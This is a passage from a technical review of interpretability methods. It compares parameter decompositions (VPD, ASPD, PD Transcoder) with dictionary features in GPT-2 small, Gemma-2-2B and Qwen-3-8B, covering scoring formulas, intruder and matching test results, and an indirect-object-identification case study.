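The overlap for the write effect should use a feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires. The overlap for the read effect should use the decoder direction $d_i$, which is what disappears when the feature is removed. In their analysis of how components and features interact, Cao and colleagues instead pair write directions with decoder directions and read directions with encoder directions. The rankings will agree if each feature's two directions are close to each other, but their scores don't measure the effect of removing anything.

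### A small example

Suppose a component has $v=(1,0,0)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8,0)$, and its importance is 1 on the activation $x=(2,5,-1)$. Its response is $v\cdot x=2$, so it writes $2u=(1.2,1.6,0)$.

Suppose the upstream dictionary reconstructs most of $x$ from two features. A "princess" feature has decoder direction $(1,0,0)$ and activation 2, and a "past-tense verb" feature has decoder direction $(0,1,0)$ and activation 5. The princess feature contributes 2 to the component's response, and the verb feature contributes nothing, although it is more active. Someone labelling the component from passages might well have mentioned verbs.

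Suppose that, downstream, a "women" feature has the encoder direction $(0.6,0.8,0)$ and a "royalty" feature has the encoder direction $(1,0,0)$. The component adds $1.2\times0.6+1.6\times0.8=2.0$ to the input of "women" and 1.2 to the input of "royalty". "Royalty" gets a score more than half as large as that of "women" because the two encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A list of the highest-scoring features would therefore name the component "women, royalty", even though it writes exactly along the "women" direction.

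We can reduce the overlap by rebuilding the written vector from as few features as possible instead of scoring each feature separately. If the decoder direction of "women" is also $(0.6,0.8,0)$, that feature alone reconstructs the whole vector, so "royalty" is not needed.

The approximation can also give the wrong size for a write effect. Suppose both features have a bias of $-1.5$ and nothing else in the activation lies along their directions. Removing the component then lowers the activation of "women" from 0.5 to 0, so the true write effect is 0.5, not 2.0. "Royalty" is inactive either way, so its true write effect on this token is 0. The approximation is exact only when a feature stays active after the removal.

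### One side at a time

Most dictionaries describe the residual stream, but no attention or MLP matrix both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. A residual-stream dictionary can therefore describe either what a weight component reads or what it writes, but not both.

| Matrix | Reads from | Writes to | Side the dictionary can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Residual stream | Query and key spaces of the heads | Read |
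| Value | Residual stream | Value spaces of the heads | Read |
| Attention output | Combined values from the heads | Residual stream | Write |
| MLP input | Residual stream | Neurons, before the nonlinearity | Read |
| MLP output | Neurons, after the nonlinearity | Residual stream | Write |

A full name then requires joining two components. Cao and colleagues do this in GPT-2 small, using components from their joint method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). In the layer-7 MLP, an input component active in contexts mentioning NBC, ABC and Fox reads upstream features for news organisations. Its strongest link is to an output component active in broader news contexts, which writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. They interpret the pair as a step from particular organisations to news in general.

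The example shows the kind of name the approach can produce, but it was picked by hand. The link between the two components was calculated by multiplying the overlap between the first component's write direction and the second's read direction by an average of how active the two are together. This calculation leaves out the nonlinearity between the matrices, which may change what the second component receives.

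The alternative is to train another dictionary where the matrix writes. Researchers could then name both what the matrix reads and what it writes. However, features in query space, for example, have no existing labels, so researchers would have to infer the labels from passages as well.

### Links between transcoder features

Researchers who trace circuits with transcoders had already run into the same calculation. For two features on the same token, the fixed weight that links them in an attribution graph is an overlap between directions. With a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ sums over every layer that the source writes into before the target reads:

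$$V_{s\to t}=\sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{(k)}\cdot e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{(k)}$ is the source's write direction into layer $k$, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. The weight doesn't depend on the prompt. Links between different tokens also run through attention heads, though, and the attention pattern changes with the prompt, so only part of each such link is fixed. A complete table of these weights therefore wouldn't fully describe how the network's features are connected.

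The table is much less useful than it looks. With features in superposition, almost every pair of directions overlaps a little, so almost every pair of features has a nonzero link, whether or not the network uses it. Anthropic's researchers describe this problem in their 2025 work on circuit tracing, and Chris Olah, Nicholas Turner and Tom Conerly of Anthropic also wrote an informal note about it, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

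Two random directions in a 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.036. If 100,000 source features could feed one target, about 560 of them would have a similarity to it stronger than ±0.1 by chance, so a real link of 0.1 would be hard to tell apart from them. Few of these chance overlaps matter on any single prompt, because only a small fraction of the sources are active. But two features that never occur in the same text can have a strong link that has no effect.

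Anthropic's remedy is to multiply each link by a statistic from real text, such as the source's average activation on tokens where the target is active. A link then scores zero if its source and target are never active together, but the links depend on the researcher's choice of text as well as on the weights.

Cao and colleagues' link between two components has the same form,

$$\text{link}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[g_{t,c_2}\,g_{t,c_1}(v_{c_1}\cdot x_t)\big]\;(u_{c_1}\cdot v_{c_2}),$$

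but for links between components and features they use the bare overlap. That is the version most exposed to interference. With tens of thousands of features to compare against one read direction, some of the highest overlaps may belong to features that are never active when the component is. The approximate write effect avoids this because it averages over tokens on which the feature is active.

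### Cases where the names become unreliable

Query and key components have no meaning on their own write side, because the model only ever uses their outputs together. In head $h$, the attention score between a later token $t$ and an earlier token $t'$ is a sum over pairs of query components $q$ and key components $k$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{q,k}(v_q\cdot x_t)\,\big(u_q^{h}\cdot u_k^{h}\big)\,(v_k\cdot x_{t'}).$$

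The vectors $u_q^h$ and $u_k^h$ are the parts of the write directions that belong to head $h$, which has $d_h$ dimensions. It is natural to name query and key components in pairs, using one set of features for the later token and another for the earlier one. In Goodfire's model, the linking-verb query component pairs with one key component for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", mostly in the fourth of layer 1's six heads. The first pair might be named "on a linking verb, look back for 'it'", but even that would overstate its precision, because the pair also attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

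The name of a pair of query and key components may also need to include the distance between tokens. Goodfire's model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the same pair can interact strongly at short distances and weakly at long ones. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of components. Layer 1 of Goodfire's model has 720 pairs in use. Cao and colleagues' decomposition of GPT-2 small has 6,144 components per matrix, or about 38 million pairs in each layer.

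Normalisation is a smaller problem. Each module rescales the residual stream according to its overall size before reading it, so what a component receives from an earlier write depends on everything else in the stream. If the rest of the stream doubles the overall size, the effect of that write halves. On a single token, this scales all upstream features equally and doesn't change their ranking, but it does affect averages over many tokens and comparisons between layers. Cao and colleagues include the rescaling when they score features against a read direction, but leave it out of the links between components in different layers.

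A more serious problem is that the read effect can miss features that are active on the same tokens. Suppose a component's importance is 1 whenever its response is above 1, and that "princess" and "woman" features each contribute 1.5 to the response. Removing either one leaves a response of 1.5 and an importance of 1, so both read effects are zero. But removing both would make the component unnecessary. VPD removes components in many combinations to avoid the same kind of error, and a researcher naming components would have to do something similar with features. The response-based score gives each feature 1.5, so it is worth computing alongside the read effect.

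Finally, a component may respond to something that is missing from the dictionary. The response splits into a constant, a sum over features and an error,

$$v_c\cdot x = v_c\cdot b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,(v_c\cdot d_i)+v_c\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If the "princess" feature in the small example had an activation of 1.3 instead of 2, 35% of the component's response would come from the error. The top of the feature list would look the same, so a name is much more trustworthy when it comes with the share of the response that its features account for.

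Dictionary features are poorly suited to naming components that are almost always needed, such as the pair that directs attention to recent tokens in Goodfire's model, because most features in a sparse dictionary are rarely active.

### Testing whether the names match

The closest test of this procedure on VPD components is what Cao and colleagues call meaning localisation. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix they had decomposed. For each component, they used the approximate write effect to find the SAE feature it affected most over a million held-out tokens. They sampled 200 of these component-feature pairs for each method and model. For each pair, a language model compared nine passages on which the component was active with nine on which the feature was active, and scored their meanings as similar (3), uncertain (2) or different (1). The researchers subtracted the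 average score of random pairs, so 0 is chance and the score can't exceed 2.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.31 ± 0.11 | −0.02 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.11 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's own output | 0.45 ± 0.13 | 0.07 ± 0.12 | 0.10 ± 0.14 |
| Transcoder written as weight components | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.64 ± 0.15 |
| ASPD | 1.02 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.14 |

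VPD did better than chance on GPT-2 small and Qwen-3-8B but not on Gemma-2-2B, and the names its components would have received were weak on all three models. Its low scores may have more than one cause. Cao and colleagues trained these VPD decompositions themselves, one matrix at a time, and the components on the two larger models were already hardly readable. If the passages for a component have nothing in common, no feature can match them. Counting only causal importances above 0.1, as Goodfire recommends, raised VPD's intruder score from 0.37 to 0.53 on GPT-2 small but only to 0.22 and 0.26 on the larger models. The paper gives no matching scores with that threshold.

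The formula for choosing the pairs is also flawed, because it takes the absolute value of the component's contribution but keeps the sign of the overlap $e_j\cdot u_c$. Flipping the signs of both $u_c$ and $v_c$ leaves the component's matrix unchanged but reverses every overlap, so the test would pick a different feature. The sign is fixed for transcoder features, which fire only when their response is positive, but not for VPD components, so the test may have paired some VPD components with a feature they lower. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because ASPD doesn't fix the sign either and still scored 1.02 on GPT-2 small.

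A low score can also mean that a component is one of many that write to the same feature. A component for "John" that feeds a general names feature may look only loosely similar to that feature, even though "writes to the names feature" would describe the component well. The test is evidence that naming components by the single feature they affect most does not work well for VPD as trained here. Nobody has run the test on Goodfire's more readable components.

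### Using a description as a switch

A judge's opinion that two sets of passages look alike is a fairly weak test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies a stricter test to single weights. Two of its four models are weight-sparse, meaning that training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. The other two are ordinary dense models, one of them trained on the same stories as one of the sparse models.

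They removed one weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to pick out those tokens. They then removed the weight everywhere except where a function returned true, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. They call this share the recovery. Restoring the weight only where the function returned false gives a second share, the inverse, which should be small. The score is

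$$\text{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\,1-\text{inverse}).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If the loss is still 0.00008 too high when the weight is present only where the function returns true, the recovery is 0.8. If it is 0.00034 too high when the weight is present only elsewhere, the inverse is 0.15. The score is 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75. They rejected functions that returned true on more than half of all tokens, because such a function could pass without describing anything.

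The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On one new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse transformers as 12 to 31%, but the strictest results are 15.0% and 9.6%. The absolute numbers also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions. The four models ranked in the same order throughout, and the gap between sparse and dense models grew as the test became stricter. Single weights in dense models almost never have a short description that holds up, which is a good reason to look for better units, such as weight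 components.

Some of their cases suggest that a component's name may need to refer to earlier tokens. One weight in the Python model helps stop the model from closing a quotation too early. The best description of this weight scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also refer to the eight tokens before. The current token is also not enough to describe Goodfire's linking-verb component, because its importance depends on an earlier word.

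In another case, a neuron in the sparse stories model seemed to detect speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Among the 20 strongest of its 86 nonzero input weights, some raise its activation on speech verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or at punctuation. The passages where the neuron is most active show only the effect of the weights that raise its activation. A name for a weight component should therefore also include the features that lower its response, which can be identified from the sign of $v_c\cdot d_i$.

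Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. They hope to apply the method to dense models once someone finds an interpretable way to divide the parameters. Weight components are a candidate, and dictionary features could replace the Python functions. A researcher would keep a component only on tokens where the feature that names it is active, and measure how much of the component's effect on the loss remains.

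## Training a dictionary and a weight decomposition together

Labeling weight components after training works only if each one happens to match a dictionary feature, and few of VPD's components did. Cao and colleagues therefore train the dictionary and the components together, so that each component has its own feature. They published this method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), in September 2026.

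### One encoder for features and components

ASPD is a substitute for a loss that penalises the read and write effects directly and that its developers considered too expensive to compute. Let $A_{i,c}(t)$ be whichever effect applies to feature $i$ and component $c$ on token $t$. With $F$ features, $C$ components and texts of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ground}}=\mathcal{L}_c+\frac{\lambda}{CF}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_c |A_{i,c}(t)|\Big].$$

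The first term keeps the components accurate. The second drives most of the effects to zero, leaving each component strongly linked to only a few features. With 36,864 features and as many components, every token has about 1.36 billion pairs. Most of these pairs can be skipped, because removing an inactive feature or component changes nothing. If 32 of each were active on a token, a few dozen removals would cover every nonzero effect. Training would still be many times slower, and Cao and colleagues don't report trying this shortcut.

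Instead they set $F=C$ and let one encoder do both jobs. The encoder takes an activation $r_t$ from the residual stream and returns $C$ numbers, most of them zero. The number $s_c(r_t)$ is the activation of feature $c$, and it also switches weight component $c$ on or off:

$$g_{t,c}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_c(r_t)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The components that are on rebuild the output $y_t$ of the matrix from its input $x_t$, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds the residual stream from the features. Each task has its own loss:

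$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\big\lVert y_t-\sum_c g_{t,c}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c\big\rVert^2\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\lVert r_t-d(s(r_t))\rVert^2\Big].$$

Training divides each error by the variance of its target and weights the two losses equally. Sparsity comes from BatchTopK, a rule borrowed from recent SAEs that keeps the largest activations across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Tokens average 32 active features, but a single token can have more or fewer. ASPD uses two other SAE techniques. One revives features that have stopped firing. The other requires each of the first sixteenth, eighth, quarter and half of the features to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which discourages the dictionary from replacing broad features with narrow ones.

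The strength of an active feature has no effect on its component's contribution. If a "princess" feature has an activation of 3 on some token and $v_c\cdot x_t$ is $-0.5$, the component adds $-0.5\,u_c$, just as it would if the activation were 0.1. The shared encoder guarantees that a feature and its component are active on the same tokens, but it does not make $v_c$ line up with the feature's direction or make $u_c$ write anything related to princesses.

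The on/off switch also raises a problem that Cao and colleagues don't discuss. Training uses gradients to adjust the encoder, but a step from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Unless their code substitutes an artificial gradient, as some SAE methods do, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}$ can't change the encoder at all. The dictionary would then be an ordinary SAE of the residual stream, and the weight components would be fitted to features learned without regard to the weight decomposition.

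### Where the encoder gets its input

ASPD's encoder always uses the residual stream, because Cao and colleagues found that using the matrix's own input $x_t$ can cause problems inside a module. Between the two MLP matrices, for example, most components end up firing on a handful of unrelated tokens. They suspect that activations inside a module carry too little of the information in the residual stream to support a varied dictionary. For the query, key and value matrices, the encoder takes the stream just before attention, and for both MLP matrices it takes the stream just before the MLP. For the attention output matrix, it takes the stream just after attention, because the earlier stream lacks the information that the heads bring in from other tokens.

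The residual stream contains many features that a given matrix ignores. Cao and colleagues assume that components paired with such features will have small weights, but they don't test the assumption.

These choices determine what a component's feature describes. For the query, key, value and MLP input matrices, it describes what the matrix receives. For the attention output matrix, it describes the stream after the matrix has written to it, so $r_t$ already includes $y_t$ and the switches depend on the output that the components are supposed to rebuild. Someone studying the original model can record $r_t$, but the components can't replace the matrix in a running model without also running the original. The MLP output matrix is the most awkward case, because its feature describes the stream before the neurons act, while the component reads from the neurons and writes to the stream afterwards.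 Cao and colleagues say that the stream after the MLP would also work and that they did not compare the two.

### The transcoder as a special case

Cao and colleagues claim that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, and therefore a parameter decomposition method. The special case sets $r_t=x_t$, drops $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$, and uses the read directions as the encoder, so that $s_c=v_c\cdot x_t$ before BatchTopK. A component that is on then has a positive response and contributes $(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c$, while a component that is off contributes nothing. Apart from biases, a transcoder feature with encoder direction $v_c$ and write direction $u_c$ does the same. They call this version PD Transcoder, and it is the "transcoder written as weight components" in the matching test.

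The algebra is correct, but it applies to a transcoder trained to imitate a single matrix. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, including the nonlinearity between the two matrices. Its features still form rank-one matrices $u_cv_c^\top$, but these map the MLP's input directly to its output, and the network has no such matrix to subtract them from. So the result doesn't turn the transcoders used in circuit tracing into weight decompositions, and the complaint that they compute differently from the MLPs they replace still applies.

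For a single matrix, the correspondence also shows how little the weights contribute. The output $y=Wx$ always lies in the range of $W$, meaning the set of vectors that $W$ can produce. Removing whatever part of a write direction lies outside this range can't make the reconstruction worse, so we can assume that $u_c=Wd_c$ for some vector $d_c$. Writing $f_c$ for $g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$, the error becomes

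$$\Big\lVert y-\sum_c f_c\,u_c\Big\rVert^2=\Big\lVert W\Big(x-\sum_c f_c\,d_c\Big)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the error of an SAE trained on the matrix's input, with decoder directions $d_c$. A transcoder of one matrix is therefore an SAE of its input that ignores errors the matrix discards. If $W$ is a rotation, it discards nothing, and the transcoder is an SAE with a rotated decoder. The same algebra applies to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}$ in ASPD, except that the switches come from $r_t$. Both methods are therefore open to Apollo Research's objection that SAEs may find features of the activations and not features that the network computes with.

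### How readable the components are

To compare methods, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the MLP input matrix of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, the MLP output matrix of layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B. Each run used 2 billion tokens of text and was meant to end with an average of 32 active components per token. The decompositions had 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the larger models.

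Their intruder test used 200 components per method, each with four passages on which it fired and one from another component. The overlap score for two components is the number of distinct tokens both fire on divided by the number at least one fires on, so 0 means they share no tokens. The reported overlap is the average over pairs from a sample of 500 components. The table lists the intruder score, then the overlap. The margins of error are 0.02 to 0.04 for the intruder scores and at most 0.01 for the overlaps.

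| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.03 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's own output | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

On the intruder test, ASPD is clearly ahead of PD Transcoder on GPT-2 small, far ahead on Gemma-2-2B, and tied with it on Qwen-3-8B. On the matching test, which compares a component's passages with those of the feature it writes to, the two are level on all three models. Cao and colleagues attribute PD Transcoder's poor intruder result on Gemma-2-2B to its input, which comes from inside the MLP. But PD Transcoder did as well as ASPD on Qwen-3-8B's attention output matrix, whose input also comes from inside a module. They did not include a PD Transcoder that takes its switches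 from the residual stream, which would have shown how much of ASPD's lead comes from the input site and how much from the second loss.

A bigger problem is that the intruder test depends only on when a component fires. In ASPD, a component fires exactly when its dictionary feature does, so the score measures the dictionary. An SAE trained on the same residual stream would probably score about as well without any weight components. ASPD's score of 0.62 on Gemma-2-2B is therefore good evidence that its features are readable, but it doesn't show whether $u_cv_c^\top$ does something that fits the feature. The matching test measures that fit, and ASPD scored only 0.30 out of a possible 2 on Gemma-2-2B.

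Adding a loss on the matrix's own output to VPD's training helped less than Cao and colleagues suggest. They state that it improved interpretability and diversity on all three models, but on Qwen-3-8B the intruder score barely moved and the overlap rose from 0.18 to 0.24. Combining this loss with Goodfire's threshold of 0.1 on causal importance worked better. The intruder scores were 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B, above PD Transcoder's 0.29, and 0.34 on Qwen-3-8B. These scores are well above chance, but the components are hard to read.

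### In what sense these are parts of the matrix

ASPD has no loss that makes its components add up to $W$, and none that tests what happens when unneeded components stay on. On each token, the components that are on form a low-rank matrix

$$W_t=\sum_{c\,:\,g_{t,c}=1}u_cv_c^\top,$$

and training asks only that $W_tx_t$ be close to $Wx_t$. The two matrices have to agree about one vector, the activation on that token. Cao and colleagues don't publish the remaining error, or the rise in the model's prediction error when the components stand in for the matrix, so it isn't clear how well they agree even there.

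In the days-of-the-week example, if each day has its own component, the seven add up to 3.5 times the matrix. Subtracting the Monday component from the matrix would remove Monday's vector, as intended. But it would also shrink Thursday's and Friday's vectors to 43% of their length, because they point almost the opposite way from Monday's, even though the Monday component was off for both.

Explanations of single tokens also fail to combine. Monday's vector passes correctly through the Monday component alone, and Tuesday's through the Tuesday component alone, but with both components on, Monday's vector comes out 47% too long and tilted towards Tuesday's. Bushnaq and colleagues designed mechanistic faithfulness to rule this out. They want the components that explain two different inputs to work for both when combined, so that researchers can build a description of the whole model from explanations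 of single prompts.

They give an extreme example of the danger, a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the training data, each chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, plus a final component that makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition would be sparse, accurate and parameter-faithful, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Only the requirement that unneeded components can be removed in any combination rules it out. ASPD can't memorise 2 billion tokens with 36,864 components, but nothing prevents the milder problem of components specialising more than the matrix does.

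Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a related reason for studying the raw weights of sparse models. Researchers who do this don't have to ask whether a decomposition reflects the model or the training objective. That question is harder to answer for ASPD than for VPD, because ASPD's components have to match the weights in fewer ways.

Cao and colleagues justify leaving out the two losses with experiments on PD Transcoder and on VPD trained with the local loss. The table gives the intruder scores.

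| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| PD Transcoder, components must sum to the matrix | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| PD Transcoder, unneeded components must be removable | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The same, without the sum requirement | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The same, without the removal requirement | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

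Both losses generally hurt PD Transcoder, especially the removal requirement. The results for VPD are mixed, since dropping the removal requirement lowered its score by a third on GPT-2 small but raised it slightly on the larger models. The matching scores were also mixed. The sum requirement raised PD Transcoder's score on GPT-2 small from 0.94 to 1.14, but this gain is within the margin of error.

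These experiments don't settle whether ASPD could have kept the losses. Cao and colleagues never added them to ASPD, and they added them to PD Transcoder only one at a time, although VPD relies on both. Their version of the removal loss used random masks that switched components fully on or off, because VPD's adversarial search didn't fit the architecture. They varied the removal loss's weight from 0.0011 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.4 on Qwen-3-8B to keep it in proportion to the other loss.

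The fall in PD Transcoder's scores also has two possible explanations. The removal requirement may make readable components harder to find. But a transcoder with 24,576 features for a matrix of rank 768 has probably split the matrix more finely than the weights allow, in which case destroying the split is what the requirement is meant to do. Cao and colleagues partly accept the second explanation. They still think the loss provides important properties, since it should make components separately editable and prevent feature splitting, but they doubt that such components can be found in practice and leave the question to future work.

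### Does VPD fail on larger models?

VPD's scores on the larger models seem to contradict its developers, who announced four months earlier that the approach was nearly ready to use at scale. Whether the scores do contradict that claim depends largely on how Cao and colleagues ran VPD.

They used the main parts of VPD as published: the learned importance network, random and adversarial masks, three adversarial steps per training step, and Goodfire's learning rates. But the baseline departs in several ways from the recipe Bushnaq and colleagues wrote for applying VPD to new models.

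| Setting | Goodfire's small model, or its recipe | Baseline on the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 13 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| Components per matrix | At most 4.7 times the matrix's maximum rank; ideally within about twice the number needed | 32, 16 and 9 times the maximum rank |
| Weight of the minimality penalty | 0.0002, retuned for each new model | 0.00001 for all three models |
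| Width of the importance network | Wider than the model's residual stream | Narrower than the residual stream |

According to the recipe, the minimality penalty, the learning rate and the adversarial learning rate need the most tuning, but Cao and colleagues used the same values of all three on every model. Because they decomposed one matrix at a time, while Goodfire decomposed 24 together, a smaller network, a smaller penalty and less text may have been enough. That difference is a weaker justification for the number of components they used, because the recipe specifies that number for each matrix separately.

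Bushnaq and colleagues warn that too small a penalty leaves too many components active, and Cao and colleagues did see overly dense components in their VPD runs. To check whether this explained the failure, Cao and colleagues added a mechanism that adjusts the penalty during training until about 32 components are active. This didn't help, as the intruder score fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on GPT-2 small and from 0.22 to 0.20 on Qwen-3-8B. Density therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the other differences remain possible explanations.

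The two groups also ran different intruder tests. Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder passage on which the component under test does not fire. Cao and colleagues took theirs from another component of the same decomposition, so the intruder may not be out of place if the two components fire on much the same tokens. VPD's overlap on Gemma-2-2B was 0.44, so part of its chance-level score may reflect repetition among the components rather than a lack of meaning in each one. Repetition is also a defect, because a decomposition full of near-duplicates is not much use.

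On balance, the results show that a fairly standard VPD setup doesn't work on single matrices of larger models without further tuning, but they don't rule out that VPD could be made to work there. The fairest comparison would run VPD on all of a model's matrices at once, as Goodfire intended. Cao and colleagues describe an importance network for a VPD run on all of GPT-2 small but report no results from it. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated their comparison in print, nor does Goodfire appear to have replied.

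Goodfire's researchers have been more cautious elsewhere than in the announcement. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their model is still small, and expect larger ones to need better adversarial search and better importance networks. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey call applying parameter decomposition to large models "a costly and risky endeavor" because it needs so much computing power. They propose decomposing only the parts of a network that handle chosen inputs, and using one large catch-all component for everything else. From a four-block transformer, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This targeted approach would be less necessary if running the full method on large models took less computing power.

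Methods with fewer requirements already scale to larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies its method to Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 400 times the size of Goodfire's model, and one variant needs only the weights and no data.

### All of GPT-2 small at once

For their case studies, Cao and colleagues trained ASPD jointly on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. Each matrix has 6,144 components, eight times its maximum rank, for a total of 442,368. To save computation, the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one encoder, and the attention output matrix and both MLP matrices share another. The model therefore has 147,456 separate features, each of which controls three weight components. For example, component 1,178 in layer 3 fires on "John" in the query, key and value matrices.

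Sharing one list of features across the three matrices keeps the decomposition manageable, but it assumes that the same list suits all three. In layer 1 of Goodfire's small model, VPD kept about 15 times as many components for the value matrix as for the query matrix. If GPT-2 small is similar, ASPD is forcing quite different matrices to share features.

To connect components across matrices, they use the same link score that joined the two news components in layer 7. For a single prompt, they adapt the score to attention. A value component $c_1$ on an earlier token $t'$ affects an output component $c_2$ on a later token $t$ through head $h$ by

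$$A^h_{t,t'}\;(v_{c_1}\cdot x_{t'})\;\big(u^h_{c_1}\cdot v^h_{c_2}\big),$$

if both components are on. Here $A^h_{t,t'}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $t'$, and the superscripts pick out the parts of the two directions that belong to the head. The version averaged over a whole corpus omits the attention pattern and compares the two components on the same token. This looks like a mistake for attention, where the components of a pair normally act on different tokens. A query component for verbs and a key component for names might never fire on the same token, and their average link would be zero however strongly they interacted.

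Cao and colleagues tested the prompt version on one of the best-understood circuits in interpretability, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that produce this answer and grouped them by role. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to look for the weight components behind each role. They ranked components by the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", which takes one forward and one backward pass. Then they deleted pairs of query and key components from the weights and recomputed the head's attention.

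| Head | Role | Attention on this prompt | Components behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 11 | Previous token | From "went" to the first "John" | Query: token after a name. Key: names |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Query and key: "John" |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Query: names. Key: token after a name |
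| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | From "to" to the second "John" | Query: prepositions. Key: names and pronouns, more strongly when repeated |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | From "to" to "Mary" | Query: prepositions and contexts around a name. Key: names |

An induction head attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The S-inhibition heads write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name, here "John". The links between components fit this account. The previous-token head writes "follows a name" onto "went", and the induction head uses this to find "went" when "John" appears again. The duplicate-token and induction heads both feed the S-inhibition head, whose output affects the name mover's queries.

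Tests on artificial prompts support some of the labels. One test used 60 random tokens followed by the same 60 again, and measured how much more strongly each component responded to the second copy. The supposed induction component ranked fifth among those with at least a quarter of their read direction in that head. When the second copy was shuffled, the duplicate-token component ranked first.

The circuit was a sensible choice because the right answer is known, but that also made the test easier. Cao and colleagues trained ASPD without information about the circuit, then used the published description to decide which heads and token positions to examine. The test therefore shows that ASPD's components can fill in details of a known mechanism, but not whether researchers could use them to find an unknown one. They also judged each deletion by its effect on attention and did not report whether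 it changed the model's preference for "Mary".

The explanation of the final step is incomplete. The most important value component in the name-mover head fires on words for women. It suppresses an output component that predicts a man's name and promotes one that predicts a woman's. This is enough to choose between "Mary" and "John", but would not help with a prompt containing two women's names. Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary" in this head, and none for "the token after John" in the induction head. They suggest that using more components per matrix might reveal more specific ones. They also found many components labelled as firing after a name, but only a few of them mattered, and they say this could be feature splitting.

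The news example has a different weakness. It has two components, one for particular news organisations and one for news in general, and features in the residual stream before the MLP determine whether each is on. The second component is on only when the general news feature is already active there. The MLP may strengthen the general concept or pass it on, but the example doesn't show that the MLP derives it from the names of the organisations.

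## Using each method to test the other

ASPD's intruder scores measure the dictionary that ASPD trains, and VPD's training optimises robustness to masks. Good results on such tests show that training worked. But to find out whether the parts a method returns exist in the network, a researcher needs a test that the method's training did not optimise for and that rests on different assumptions.

Dictionaries and parameter decomposition could each be used to test the other. An SAE is trained on activations without using the weights, so the weights can be used to check its features. A dictionary can in turn be used to check what VPD's components read and write, because VPD isn't designed to describe activations. These tests are not fully independent, since both methods favour explanations with few active parts, use linear directions, and learn from text that a researcher chose. An error that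 comes from one of these shared assumptions could pass the test in either direction.

### Checking dictionary features against the weights

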